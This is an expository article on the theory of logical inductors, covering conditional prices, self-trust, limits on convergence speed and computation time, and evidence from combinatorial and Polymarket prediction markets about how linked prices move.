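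The conditional price is capped at 1 because prices can be incoherent on any particular day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences. On day 17, the price of "φ and ψ" might be 12 cents while the price of ψ is only 1 cent, which would make the conditional price 1,200% without the cap. They also set the conditional price to 1 when ψ has a price of 0, which makes both φ and "not φ" certain given ψ.

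### Betting on a condition

A trader can bet at the conditional price using ordinary shares. In the twin prime example, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 60 cents and sells three quarters of a share of ψ, also for 60 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing.

| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | Owed on ψ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $1 | 75 cents | 25 cents |
| only ψ true | $0 | 75 cents | −75 cents |
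| ψ false | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This is the same as buying φ at 75 cents with a full refund if ψ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues use such packages to prove that the conditional prices given ψ are a logical inductor over the theory Γ with ψ added as an axiom, a property called closure under conditioning. If some trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could copy each of its trades with a package and exploit the original market.

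When the ratio is above 1, the cap lets the first trader buy φ at $1, but the copy would have to pay more. The copy therefore phases out these purchases, which could never have made a profit, and doing so costs it less than $1 in total.

It follows that conditional prices converge and become coherent in the limit, like any logical inductor's prices. If Γ and ψ together prove φ, the conditional price of φ given ψ goes to $1, whether or not anyone ever proves ψ. The theorem also allows a growing list of conditions, with the first n assumed on day n. For example, we can start with a market over pure logic, assume one more axiom of PA each day, and get a logical inductor over PA.

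### What happens when the proof arrives

If ψ is a theorem, its price goes to $1. Because final prices are coherent, "φ and ψ" ends at the same price as φ, so the conditional price converges to

P∞(φ and ψ) / P∞(ψ) = P∞(φ) / 1 = P∞(φ).

In the long run, then, the conditional price and the ordinary price agree.

On the day the process publishes ψ, the price of φ need not equal its earlier conditional price given ψ. A textbook Bayesian who learns ψ immediately adopts the old conditional probability, here 75 cents. No theorem can guarantee that every logical inductor does this on a given day, because we could set the price of φ to 10 cents that day and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm also has no step that looks up the conditional price. In the earlier example with three traders, publishing φ didn't change any price for the first five days.

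A trader could profit from a gap that kept recurring. Suppose that φ regularly cost 65 cents after ψ was published, when its conditional price had been 75 cents. The trader could sell the package beforehand and buy a share of φ for 65 cents once ψ was on the list. It would then be 10 cents ahead whether φ was true or false, and it would break even whenever Γ refuted ψ. If it kept only one package open at a time, it would never risk more than 25 cents on that package. If there were infinitely many such pairs, each ψ was eventually resolved, and the gaps lasted long enough for the trader to notice them, it would exploit the market. So the conditional price can be a poor forecast for any one proof, but its errors can't follow a pattern this simple forever.

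Demski connects logical induction with the "radical probabilism" of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who re-examined what Dutch book arguments establish. Demski considers the Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability solid. Jeffrey rejected the further claim that a rational person may change their beliefs only by conditioning on something they have become certain of.

### Conditions that turn out to be impossible

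Closure under conditioning gives no information about the conditional prices if Γ refutes ψ. Adding ψ to the theory then produces a contradiction, and after some day no plausible worlds remain. A trader's possible gains are limited to those it made before that day, so no trader can exploit any market over this theory, including one that prices every sentence at 17 cents forever. Any prices therefore count as a logical inductor over this theory, including the conditional ones.

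People often reason about conditions that are in fact impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 1993 a mathematician could have sensibly described what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, such as the existence of elliptic curves that are not modular. Once the theorem was proved, anything could be derived from its negation, including 1 = 2. Questions about what would be true in an impossible case are called counterpossible. They matter in decision theory because a program that compares three actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, although its code allows only one of them.

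A logical inductor might handle such questions well while the refutation is far off, since its prices have to allow for ψ being true. Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this. *Counterfactual Induction*, a post proposing an alternative, explains why the conditional prices may be bad. Markets often price refutable sentences near 0 long before the refutation arrives, and a trader then needs very little money to distort the ratio of two tiny prices. Suppose ψ costs 0.1 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 0.01 cents, for a conditional price of 10%. A trader that bids "φ and ψ" up to 0.09 cents raises the conditional price to 90%, and can buy over 1,000 shares for a dollar.

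The post's alternative is based on the lengths of proofs. Roughly, φ gets a low value in the impossible world ψ if it is much quicker to derive a contradiction from φ and ψ together than from ψ alone. These values need not be probabilities. In the post's example, exactly one of four events happens, and "one of these three events happens" has a value of one half for each choice of three. The probabilities of these four statements must add up to 3, but their values add up to 2. A market whose prices were probabilities would therefore lose $1 to anyone who sold it a share of each.

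### Expecting a later price

A sentence of arithmetic can describe a price on a later day, so traders can bet on that price. To turn these bets into a forecast, Garrabrant and colleagues define an expectation for any quantity X that Γ proves to have a single value between 0 and 1:

Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")] / n.

On day 4, for example, the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" might cost $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents. The expectation of X is then 2.40/4 = 0.6.

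Let f be a deferral function, and let X₁, X₂, … be quantities that an efficient program can write down. The theorem of expected future expectations is that

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("the expectation of Xₙ on day f(n)") → 0.

If Xₙ is 1 when a sentence φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes the theorem of no expected net update:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)") → 0.

Neither theorem requires Γ to decide φₙ, so both also apply to sentences independent of Γ. They hold only for large n, and neither gives a bound on how large n must be.

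The programs prg and helper from the discussion of feedback provide an example. Suppose helper will finish by day f(n) and nobody can predict its result. The later price of "prg(n) = 2" will then be 80 cents with probability 0.1 and 30 cents with probability 0.9. The expected value of that price is 35 cents, so the sentence should cost 35 cents today.

If a share of "prg(n) = 2" cost 30 cents on day n, and a bundle of shares that pays whatever that share will cost on day f(n) cost 35 cents, a trader could buy the share and sell the bundle. On day f(n), the trader could sell the share for what it owes on the bundle, apart from rounding, and keep the 5-cent difference. The formal proof follows the same two steps. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns what its own current prices are, so on day f(n) the share and the bundle have nearly equal prices. They also prove that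 prices can't keep lagging behind their later values, so the share and the bundle must have nearly equal prices on day n as well.

### Trusting a later price

The "no expected net update" theorem doesn't rule out a strange forecast that Garrabrant and colleagues describe in their 2017 paper. Suppose φ costs 50 cents, and the market is certain that its later price will be $0 if φ is true and $1 if φ is false. The expected later price is 50 cents, as the theorem requires, but anyone who believed this forecast should bet against the later price.

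A conditional form of the theorem rules this out. Give each case a weight w between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can calculate from the prices up to day f(n), and that varies continuously with them. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ · w) − Eₙ("the expectation of Xₙ on day f(n)" · w) → 0.

Let w be 1 if the later price is clearly above 70 cents and 0 if it is below. In the strange forecast, the first term is 0, because φ is false whenever its later price is high, but the second is 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents, so the two don't match. In the example with the helper, both terms are 0.1 × 80 = 8 cents. Dividing by the 10% chance of a high price gives 80%, so by today's prices, φ has an 80% chance of being true if its later price is 80 cents.

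The self-trust theorem applies this to any threshold p. Let w rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the later price of φₙ goes from p to slightly above p. For large n, and up to an error that shrinks to zero,

Eₙ("φₙ is true" · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w).

For example, φ may cost 30 cents today, with a 20% chance that it will later cost more than 95 cents. The chance that this happens and φ is true must then be at least 0.2 × 95% = 19%. Today's probability of φ, conditional on that higher later price, is therefore at least 19% / 20% = 95%.

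The threshold has to be gradual because some sentences are about their own prices. Let φₙ be "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If we assume the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the inequality would fail with a sharp threshold. With a gradual threshold, we know only that the later price is very close to 50 cents, and the conditional probability of φₙ stays at about 50%.

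Ordinary proof doesn't allow even this much trust. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then prove its own consistency.

### A later price instead of an outcome

Some outcomes never arrive, so a later price can stand in for them, for example to settle bets or to score today's prices. This helps only if the traders learn something relevant in the meantime. In the example with helper, today's price of 35 cents has an expected squared error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The later price, 80 or 30 cents, has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.205. Waiting for helper removes about 10% of the error, while waiting for prg would remove all of it.

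If the traders learn nothing, a sentence's current and future prices can match while both are far from the truth. For example, a logical inductor could price every sentence at 50 cents for the first million days. A theorem's price would then be the same on day 1,000 and day 10,000, and 50 cents too low on both. The prices of an independent sentence can match in this way forever. Two markets can settle on different final prices for it, but each market's prices come to match its own later prices, so we can't use the match to decide which market to believe.

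Self-trust concerns only what today's prices imply about later ones, so it doesn't guarantee that the later prices will be accurate by day f(n).

### Outcomes published long ago

Conditional prices measure the effect of an outcome that is still uncertain. Once ψ costs $1, the conditional price of φ given ψ equals the price of φ, so conditioning on ψ changes nothing. In science, however, old results often support new theories. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Newton's laws didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. When general relativity did, physicists counted this strongly in its favour, though they had learned nothing new about Mercury. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining this kind of support the problem of old evidence. An ideal Bayesian never faces it, because it considers every possible theory from the start and immediately draws all the consequences of each observation.

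Logical inductors can reuse old outcomes because new traders keep joining. Suppose the process has already published the outputs of prg and helper for 1,000 cases, but no trader has compared them. A trader that joins on day 5,000 can go through the old cases, find the frequencies of 80% and 30%, and bet on the next open case. The price of that case can then move on a day when the process publishes nothing new about either program.

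However, the trader earns nothing for fitting the 1,000 old cases, because it didn't bet on them. Its initial weight in the algorithm doesn't depend on them either, so it may have little influence at first, even if its rule fits them perfectly.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore claim to solve the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense. A full solution would explain how to come up with a theory like general relativity, whereas a logical inductor simply tries every efficient method of finding patterns. In 2017 they still said it was unclear whether logical inductors take advantage of old evidence.

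## Speed: what can be bounded and what cannot

Most of the theorems about logical inductors hold only in the limit or for large n. Anyone using the prices would want to know how large n has to be, for example by what day the price of a provable sentence will rise above 90 cents and stay there.

### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can answer this question for every sentence. Suppose that f takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day, and that whenever Γ proves φ,

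Pₙ(φ) > 1 − ε for every day n after f(φ, ε).

If Γ can represent computable functions, as PA can, then f is not computable. To see why, suppose that it were. We could then take any sentence φ and run two searches in parallel:

1. Look for a proof of φ from Γ.
2. Look for a day n and a whole number b such that n is later than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and the second never does because of how we defined f. If φ isn't a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but non-dogmatism keeps φ's final price below $1. If that final price is 97 cents, for example, the price stays below 98 cents from some day on, so the second search succeeds with b = 50. Exactly one search ends, so we learn whether φ is a theorem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this for a theory like PA, so f can't be computable.

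The proof needs smaller and smaller margins, because an independent sentence may end at 97 cents or at 99.9. Even with a fixed margin of 10 cents, no program can compute for every sentence a deadline after which it always costs more than 90 cents if it is a theorem. Suppose one could. For any program M, let φ be the sentence "M outputs 1". Γ proves φ if M outputs 1, and refutes it if M outputs 0. We could compute the deadlines for φ and "not φ", then go forward from the later one until either sentence costs 90 cents or less. Such a day must come, because their final prices add up to $1. If φ costs 90 cents or less that day, it isn't a theorem, so M doesn't output 1. If "not φ" does, M doesn't output 0. For every program, we could therefore name one of the two numbers that it doesn't output. This is impossible, because a program could apply the method to itself and output the number named.

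So the longest wait grows extremely fast with the length of the sentence. Let F(L) be the last day on which some theorem of at most L characters costs 90 cents or less. No computable function of L stays above F(L), not even the Ackermann function, because it would give us a computable deadline, which cannot exist. This concerns only the slowest theorems of each length, and we don't know how common they are.

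Timely prices have the same problem. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1, but no method can calculate from the program the day after which those prices stay above 90 cents. A program can list the same theorem every day, so such a method could also calculate when the price of any single theorem will stay above 90 cents, which we have just shown to be impossible.

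### Sentences with a computable deadline

The argument requires f to return a day for every sentence, including those without a proof. A deadline is possible once a proof has appeared, at least in a market designed to have one.

Suppose an efficient program can produce each day's published list. (If not, we can make the process publish more slowly.) We can then change the prices of a logical inductor over this process so that, from the day a sentence appears on the list, it costs $1 and its negation costs $0. All other prices stay the same. Listed sentences and their negations now trade at exactly what they are worth, so nobody can make or lose money on them. If a trader exploited the new market, another could exploit the old one by checking the list and copying the first trader's orders, skipping those for listed sentences and their negations and using $1 or $0 wherever the first trader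 looked up their prices. No trader can exploit the old market, so the new one is also a logical inductor.

In the new market, the deadline for a theorem is the day the process lists it. If we know that Γ decides a sentence, and the process lists every theorem, we can calculate the deadline by running the process until the sentence or its negation appears. This works for any claim about a digit of π, or about the output of a program known to halt. So the impossibility result allows computable deadlines for restricted classes of sentences, but not for sentences that may have neither a proof nor a refutation.

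However, deadlines of this kind don't help with open questions, because they depend on the proof having arrived. A bound on how long before the proof the price moves would be more useful.

### Prices on finitely many days

The logical induction criterion alone can't provide a bound on speed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor.

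The proof takes a trader that exploits one of the markets and adapts it to the other. The original trader might not exploit the second market, because its later orders can still depend on prices from the days when the markets differ. For example, it might always buy as many shares of φ as the price of φ on day 1. The adapted trader therefore uses a built-in table of the first market's prices for those days in place of the second market's prices. The table is finite, so the trader is still efficient. After the last of those days, both traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their worth can differ only by a fixed amount. The adapted trader therefore exploits the second market.

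We could therefore take a logical inductor and price "1+1=3" at 99 cents for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, and it would still be a logical inductor. So no theorem about all logical inductors can guarantee a sensible price on any particular date, and any such guarantee has to be proved for a particular algorithm.

### How many errors the profit cap allows

In the 2016 algorithm, the net profit of trader k with a budget of $1 must stay below 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, which is $6,144 for k = 10. Suppose an efficient program lists one theorem a day, and the market sometimes prices the day's theorem at only 90 cents. Trader 10 buys at that price whenever it has no other bet open, then waits until the deductive process has proven the theorem.

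If the trader buys one share each time, it gains 10 cents per bet. The cap therefore allows about 6,144 / 0.10 = 61,440 bets.

A trader that reinvests its profits reaches the cap much sooner. Suppose it starts with $1 and always stakes 99% of its wealth. A winning share turns 90 cents into $1, so the staked money grows by a ninth and the trader's total wealth by 11%. After 83 winning bets it has 1.11⁸³ ≈ $5,778. An 84th would bring it to about $6,414 and push its profit above the cap. The trader keeps 1% in reserve because Budgeter shuts down any trader that could have lost its whole budget in some plausible world.

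| Trader's place on the list | Size of the error | Limit with one share per bet | Limit with 99% of wealth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cents | 61,440 | 83 |
| 10 | 1 cent | 614,400 | 876 |
| 20 | 10 cents | 63 million | 150 |
| 100 | 10 cents | 7.6 × 10³¹ | 681 |

Each further place on the list doubles the cap, which doubles the limit for single shares. The trader that reinvests doubles its wealth about every 6.6 bets, so its limit rises by only that many.

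While a bet is open, the trader has almost no money for another, so it can't exploit further errors. The limit of 83 therefore applies to waiting periods, each lasting from a purchase to its payout. From day 10, when the trader joins, every 10-cent error falls within one of these periods, since an error at any other time would start a new bet. There can't be an 84th period, because its bet would eventually pay out and break the cap. The limit doesn't restrict how many errors a single period can contain.

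The cap also does not limit the date of the last error. The market could price every theorem correctly for a billion days and then make a mistake that opens the 83rd period. This might happen because the list of traders includes an efficient one that runs some program for n steps on day n, and starts selling true sentences only if it sees the program halt. Until then it loses nothing, so its copies still have all their money to push prices down. No computable function of the program's length limits how long it could run before halting.

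These numbers rest on several simplifications. The two strategies can't both be tenth on the same list, and the first places would probably go to trivial programs. If the list is ordered by length, about 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ shorter programs come before a 200-bit one. A trader of that length would join around day 10⁶⁰, and the cap would allow it about 10⁶¹ waiting periods. Its orders also have to be continuous, which would make some of its bets smaller and less profitable. It may detect a proof some time after the process publishes it, which lengthens the waiting period.

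### Bets that take longer and longer to pay

How long 83 bets take depends on how quickly the proofs arrive. Suppose another 10-cent pricing error appears as soon as each bet pays. If a bet made on day n pays on day 2n, each bet doubles the day number, and 83 bets multiply it by 2⁸³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴. The table assumes the first bet is on day 10.

| A bet made on day n pays on | 83 bets end on | 61,440 bets end on |
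|---|---|---|
| day n + 100 | day 8,310 | about day 6.1 million |
| day 2n | about day 9.7 × 10²⁵ | a day number with about 18,500 digits |
| day n² | day 10^(2⁸³) | day 10^(2⁶¹⁴⁴⁰) |

For comparison, the universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. With doubling delays, the trader completes only 16 bets in the first million days, turning its dollar into $5.31. It has found a flawless pattern, but it collects its winnings too slowly for its profits to correct the market. Splitting the dollar among many theorems would reduce the loss if one turned out to be false, but it wouldn't release the money any sooner.

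If the market corrects a price before the proof arrives, the trader can sell its share at, say, 95 cents, take a smaller profit and move on to the next error. The long delays in the table therefore matter most when sentences stay underpriced until they are proved.

Errors may stop long before these dates, for example because other traders find the same pattern, and rare errors may continue after them, so the dates don't predict when the market will learn the pattern. The bounds for the forecasting algorithm EvOp grow in the same way. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor note that much better bounds are possible under simplifying assumptions, such as delays that are finite on average, but they don't know which assumptions, or even what kind of bound, would suit problems whose delays keep growing.

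### How long it takes to calculate a day's prices

Calculating a market day's prices can take a computer any amount of time. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a clear proof rather than a fast algorithm, and they don't give a running time, which depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries out prices. They expect a trade-off between the time it takes to calculate day n's prices and the number of days prices take to converge, but they leave others to quantify it.

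MarketMaker's search takes a lot of computation. With 50 sentences priced in whole cents, there are 101⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰⁰ possible price lists. Each may need checking against all 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ ways of assigning true or false to the sentences. Whole cents will often be too coarse.

A better search might avoid much of this work, but there is a limit to its speed. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Suppose some program could calculate this price within n¹⁰⁰ steps on infinitely many days. An efficient trader could then run the program for n¹⁰⁰ steps each day. If it got an answer, it would know whether χₙ was true and could bet accordingly, gaining at least 50 cents. Its orders would be continuous, because the number of shares would depend on its own calculation and not on the listed price. It would exploit the market by keeping only one bet open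 at a time.

In a logical inductor, calculating the price of χₙ must therefore take more than n¹⁰⁰ steps on all but finitely many days. The same argument works for any other power of n, so the market has to be slower than every trader that must not be able to exploit it.

In a related problem, an agent can be only slightly slower than the hypotheses it tests. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that makes a series of decisions instead of pricing sentences. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and can keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall far enough short of the promises. If the hypotheses take on the order of g(t) steps in round t, an agent can meet this standard using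 on the order of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as we like.

But a slow-growing q delays learning. If the agent runs each hypothesis separately, it has time for only about q(t) of them in round t. With q(t) = log₂ t, it can't include the 20th hypothesis until about round one million, or the 100th until about round 10³⁰. Unlike a logical inductor, the agent receives its reward right after each decision and doesn't have to find consistent prices for many sentences at once. The result of Oesterheld and colleagues therefore doesn't show that a logical inductor could be as fast.

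A similar trade-off applies to the order in which traders join the 2016 market. Suppose we weighted each trader by the length of its program instead of its place on the list, and let all programs of up to n bits join by day n. The weights would still have a finite sum if no program were the beginning of another. A 200-bit trader would join by day 200 instead of around day 10⁶⁰, and the cap would allow it 1,345 waiting periods instead of 10⁶¹. But the firm might have to run as many as about 2²⁰⁰ programs on day 200.

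Counting in days can also be misleading because we can renumber them. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers keeping only the prices from day 2^(2ⁿ) for each n (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on). The result is a logical inductor even against traders that take exponential time. If such a trader exploited the shortened market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by running the exponential-time trader on the days we kept and not trading on the others. It would have enough time, since 2^(2ⁿ) eventually exceeds c × 2^(n^c) for any constant c.

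In the new numbering, the 83 bets with doubling delays end before day 7 instead of around day 10²⁶. The computer still has to do the same work, so renumbering the days doesn't make the computation faster. A convergence rate in days is informative only if we also know how long each day takes to compute.

### Weaker traders and shorter lists

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method works equally well with linear-time traders, whose number of steps is at most proportional to n. A logical inductor for polynomial-time traders is also one for linear-time traders, so the restriction loses some guarantees without adding any, and its only possible benefit is faster calculation.

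For example, suppose helper(n) takes n² steps to compute, and its result makes one output of a slower program more likely. A polynomial-time trader can use helper(1,000) on day 1,000. Without a shortcut, a linear-time trader can't use it until about day 1,000,000. The market with linear-time traders could still use the result first, but only if its days took, on average, less than a thousandth of the computing time of the other market's days.

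Another option is to fix a finite list of traders in advance. Suppose 1,000 traders all join on the first day with equal weight. The calculation behind the profit cap then gives each a cap of 3 × 1,000 × 2 = $6,000 on a budget of $1, which allows 83 bets at 90 cents with 99% of wealth. In the original algorithm, the 1,000th trader joins on day 1,000 and can make 6,659 such bets. The fixed list gives much better bounds, and the firm never runs more than 1,000 traders. But the market is no longer a logical inductor, because it has no protection against traders outside the list, however simple their strategies. Its builder has to know in advance which patterns matter.

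### Work since 2016

Ten years after "Logical Induction", nobody appears to have published a general convergence rate for logical inductors or a practical construction that meets the full criterion. The post *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* argues that faster algorithms may not be enough. An efficient approximation to a logical inductor might finish each day in a reasonable time but never reach the days on which its prices are accurate. The post compares this to a procedure that might become practical to run once, but whose majority vote is reliable only after far more runs than anyone could carry out. It concludes that we would need asymptotic results with explicit bounds before taking the prices seriously, even at very large finite steps. According to the post, such results are impossible for convergence to coherent probabilities, so they would have to concern some subtler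 property.

The limit on waiting periods is one explicit bound of this subtler kind. But the limit is 10⁶¹ periods for a 200-bit trader, which supports the criticism more than it weakens it. A useful bound would have to be far smaller, or cover a narrower class of sentences whose proofs arrive quickly.

*Math for AI safety*, the survey for mathematicians, still presented the 2016 criterion in September 2026. The open problem in the same chapter concerns a different kind of rate, one for the length of proofs. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ", then PA also proves φ. The problem is to bound the length of the shortest proof of φ when the proof of that first statement has k symbols. The survey suggests looking for a polynomial bound with explicit constants.

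With such a bound, we could say by what day some proofs would arrive. Suppose the bound were k² and the process published, on day n, every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. Then a first proof of 1,000 symbols would guarantee that φ was on the list by day 1,000,000. We would still not know how long before that day the price of φ would begin to rise.

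## Experiments and market data: how linked prices move in finite markets

Garrabrant and colleagues left it as an empirical question whether a practical market of simple traders would learn logical relations. Someone could test this by building a small market, even without useful bounds on how fast it would learn, but nobody appears to have done so. The available evidence comes from markets and forecasting programs built for other purposes, and each lacks something that the theorems assume.

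### An implementation without a crowd of traders

The nearest thing to a test is *Logical induction in Python*, a small software package that implements the 2016 algorithm and is written for simplicity rather than efficiency. At each update, the user supplies a trader and a sentence to treat as proven. The included example runs for two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" is priced at $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at $0. After the second, the two prices are reversed.

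The first pair of prices is incoherent, because both sentences are true if the sky is blue. A trader could take a free share of the "or" sentence, sell a share of "the sky is blue" for $1, and end up at least $1 ahead. Evidently no trader in the example made this bet on any scale. The example shows that the code runs, but a test of learning would need many traders, most of whom don't know in advance how the sentences are related.

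### Why fully coherent prices are hard to compute

A combinatorial prediction market sells bets on related events, such as "Duke wins the championship" and "Duke wins more games than Cornell". A program called a market maker sets the prices and takes the other side of every trade. The best-known pricing rule, from the economist Robin Hanson, starts with a list of every possible outcome. If θᵢ is the number of shares sold so far that pay $1 in outcome i, then the price of outcome i is

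e^(θᵢ/b) / (e^(θ₁/b) + e^(θ₂/b) + …),

where a larger b makes prices move more slowly. An event costs as much as all the outcomes in which it happens, added together. Prices are therefore always coherent, and a bet on one event immediately changes the prices of related ones.

Game results change linked prices just as fast. Suppose the market prices the chance of Duke winning exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 games at 10, 15, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 cents. Once Duke has won two games, the market maker drops the first two outcomes and scales up the other five, which had cost 75 cents in total, so that they add up to 100 cents. The price of six wins rises from 10 to 13.3 cents, as conditional probability requires.

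But a tournament of 63 games has 2⁶³ ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁸ outcomes, too many to add up one by one. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that calculating these prices is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even if the market severely restricts what traders can bet on.

A small example shows the connection with counting. Take three events A, B and C, which have eight possible outcomes, and set b to 1. A trader buys 20 shares of "A or B" and 20 shares of "B or C". These pay $40 in the five outcomes where both sentences are true, $20 in two others and nothing in the last. Under Hanson's rule, the trader pays

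ln(5e⁴⁰ + 2e²⁰ + 1) − ln 8 ≈ $39.53.

The trader can work out from the bill how many outcomes make both sentences true, since 8 × e^(39.53 − 40) ≈ 5. A fast way to calculate the bill would therefore give a fast way to count such outcomes, and nobody knows one for hundreds of events and hundreds of such sentences. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of pricing rules.

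These results apply to markets that are coherent at every moment. A logical inductor has to be coherent only in the limit, and until then arbitrageurs can profit from its mistakes. Practical combinatorial markets also allow some incoherence.

### Replaying a basketball tournament

Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, measured what happens to accuracy when a market maker removes arbitrage. They replayed 63,689 bets from a play-money market that Yahoo! ran during the 2010 US college basketball tournament, using three market makers:

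- The independent one runs a separate market for each quantity, such as the number of games Duke wins, and ignores all links between them.
- The linear one also enforces a set of simple rules. For example, the price of "Duke wins exactly three games" must equal the price of "Duke wins in round 3" minus the price of "Duke wins in round 4".
- The full one also searches for the nearest list of completely coherent prices, a step called projection.

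The distance to the nearest coherent prices equals the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee. In effect, the market maker does the arbitrage itself and keeps the profit.

After each result, the full market maker also checks whether each open bet can still win and whether it can still lose. It fixes the price at $1 if the bet can no longer lose and at $0 if it can no longer win. For example, Duke and Cornell could meet only in the fifth round, so a fifth win for Duke would make every bet on Cornell winning five games worthless. This step was fast even at the start of the tournament.

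Projection was much slower. Kroer and colleagues allowed it 30 minutes, and it first finished within that limit after 45 games had been played. The 18 games left had 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of results.

Accuracy is the average logarithm of the price given to the outcome that occurred, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The table shows the median improvement of the full market maker over the linear one.

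| Period | All quantities | Bets that traders had bought |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Without the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the first completed projection | 38% | 9% |

The 38% improvement in the last row is small in absolute terms, because the averages were already close to 0 late in the tournament. For example, going from −0.10 to −0.062 would raise the typical price of a true outcome from about 90 to 94 cents.

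Part of the gain is mathematically guaranteed. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who moves the prices earns b times the resulting rise in the logarithm of the true outcome's price, summed over all quantities. Projection makes only trades that can't lose money in any outcome, so it can't reduce average accuracy over all quantities at the moment it happens. The replay shows how large the gain was and that later bets did not erase it.

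The effect of settled games on open bets is harder to measure. Accuracy was level at the start of each game day and rose sharply as results came in, but the averages include settled bets, which are perfectly accurate. Comparing market makers avoids this problem because they all received the same results at the same times. The full market maker's advantage must therefore come from bets that the results hadn't settled directly. Both market makers that enforced links were also much less sensitive to each trader's budget than the independent one, because the links helped correct bad bets.

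The replay leaves out learning, however, because Kroer and colleagues wrote the rules of the tournament into the market makers. A logical inductor relies on traders to discover such links and profit from them. The traders in the replay also couldn't react to the new prices, because Kroer and colleagues had derived the orders from the original bets.

### Linked bets on Polymarket

On Polymarket, a large online prediction market, people trade mostly with each other, and linked bets can have separate order books. If the prices of linked bets are inconsistent, a trader has to notice and act to correct them. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for such inconsistencies in bets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025.

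On Polymarket, a YES share and a NO share in the same question should together cost $1. If exactly one of an event's several outcomes will happen, one YES share in each outcome should also cost $1 in total. Links between separately listed events are harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election, then checked its suggestions with a program and by hand. Only 13 pairs met their definition of a usable link.

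| Link | Where prices disagreed | Estimated profit that traders took |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one question | 7,051 of 17,218 questions | $10.6 million |
| All outcomes of one event | 662 of 1,578 events | $29.0 million |
| Two separately listed events | 10 of 11 pairs with several outcomes each | about $95,000 |

The last row is the closest to a logical inductor's task, because traders had to work out the link from the meaning of the questions. It accounts for about 0.2% of the profit. One of these pairs, a market on who would win the popular vote and one on whether the popular vote winner would become president, had 6,630 separate opportunities. But most opportunities across events arose when few people were trading, and their potential profit averaged about $100.

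The first row probably overstates how often prices disagreed. Saguillo and colleagues used the prices of completed trades and carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours when nobody traded. A YES price from noon and a NO price from two o'clock might therefore not add up to $1, even though no trader could have bought both at those prices.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) compared Polymarket's YES and NO order books over seven days in May 2026, using 308 million messages from its data feed. The books mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated errors in the feed. This is expected because Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 60 cents as an offer to sell NO at 40 cents. For bets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, they estimate an arbitrage profit of only $291,424. The estimate excludes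 gaps between YES and NO prices on a single question, as well as trades that they can't tie to a specific way of locking in the profit.

### How long the disagreements last

Gebele and colleagues also measured price inconsistencies among the outcomes of a single event, using sampled hours of order-book data from April and May 2026. Suppose an event has three outcomes. A trader who buys a YES share in each for 95 cents in total is sure to receive $1, but only when the event is over. A trader who buys a NO share in each for $1.95 in total is sure to receive $2, since two of the outcomes won't happen. Polymarket has a converter that pays out on such NO shares immediately, but it has none for the YES shares.

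| | YES shares too cheap | NO shares too cheap |
|---|---|---|
| How the trader gets paid | usually after the event | immediately, through the converter |
| Disagreements found | 2,098 | 36 |
| Median duration, if seen from start to end | 16 seconds (253 cases) | 8 seconds (5 cases) |

The medians leave out the longest gaps. Many gaps closed within seconds, but 366 of the 624 in the analysis of durations were already open near the start of the sampled hour and still open near its end, so they lasted at least 50 minutes. The median over all 624 is therefore also at least 50 minutes.

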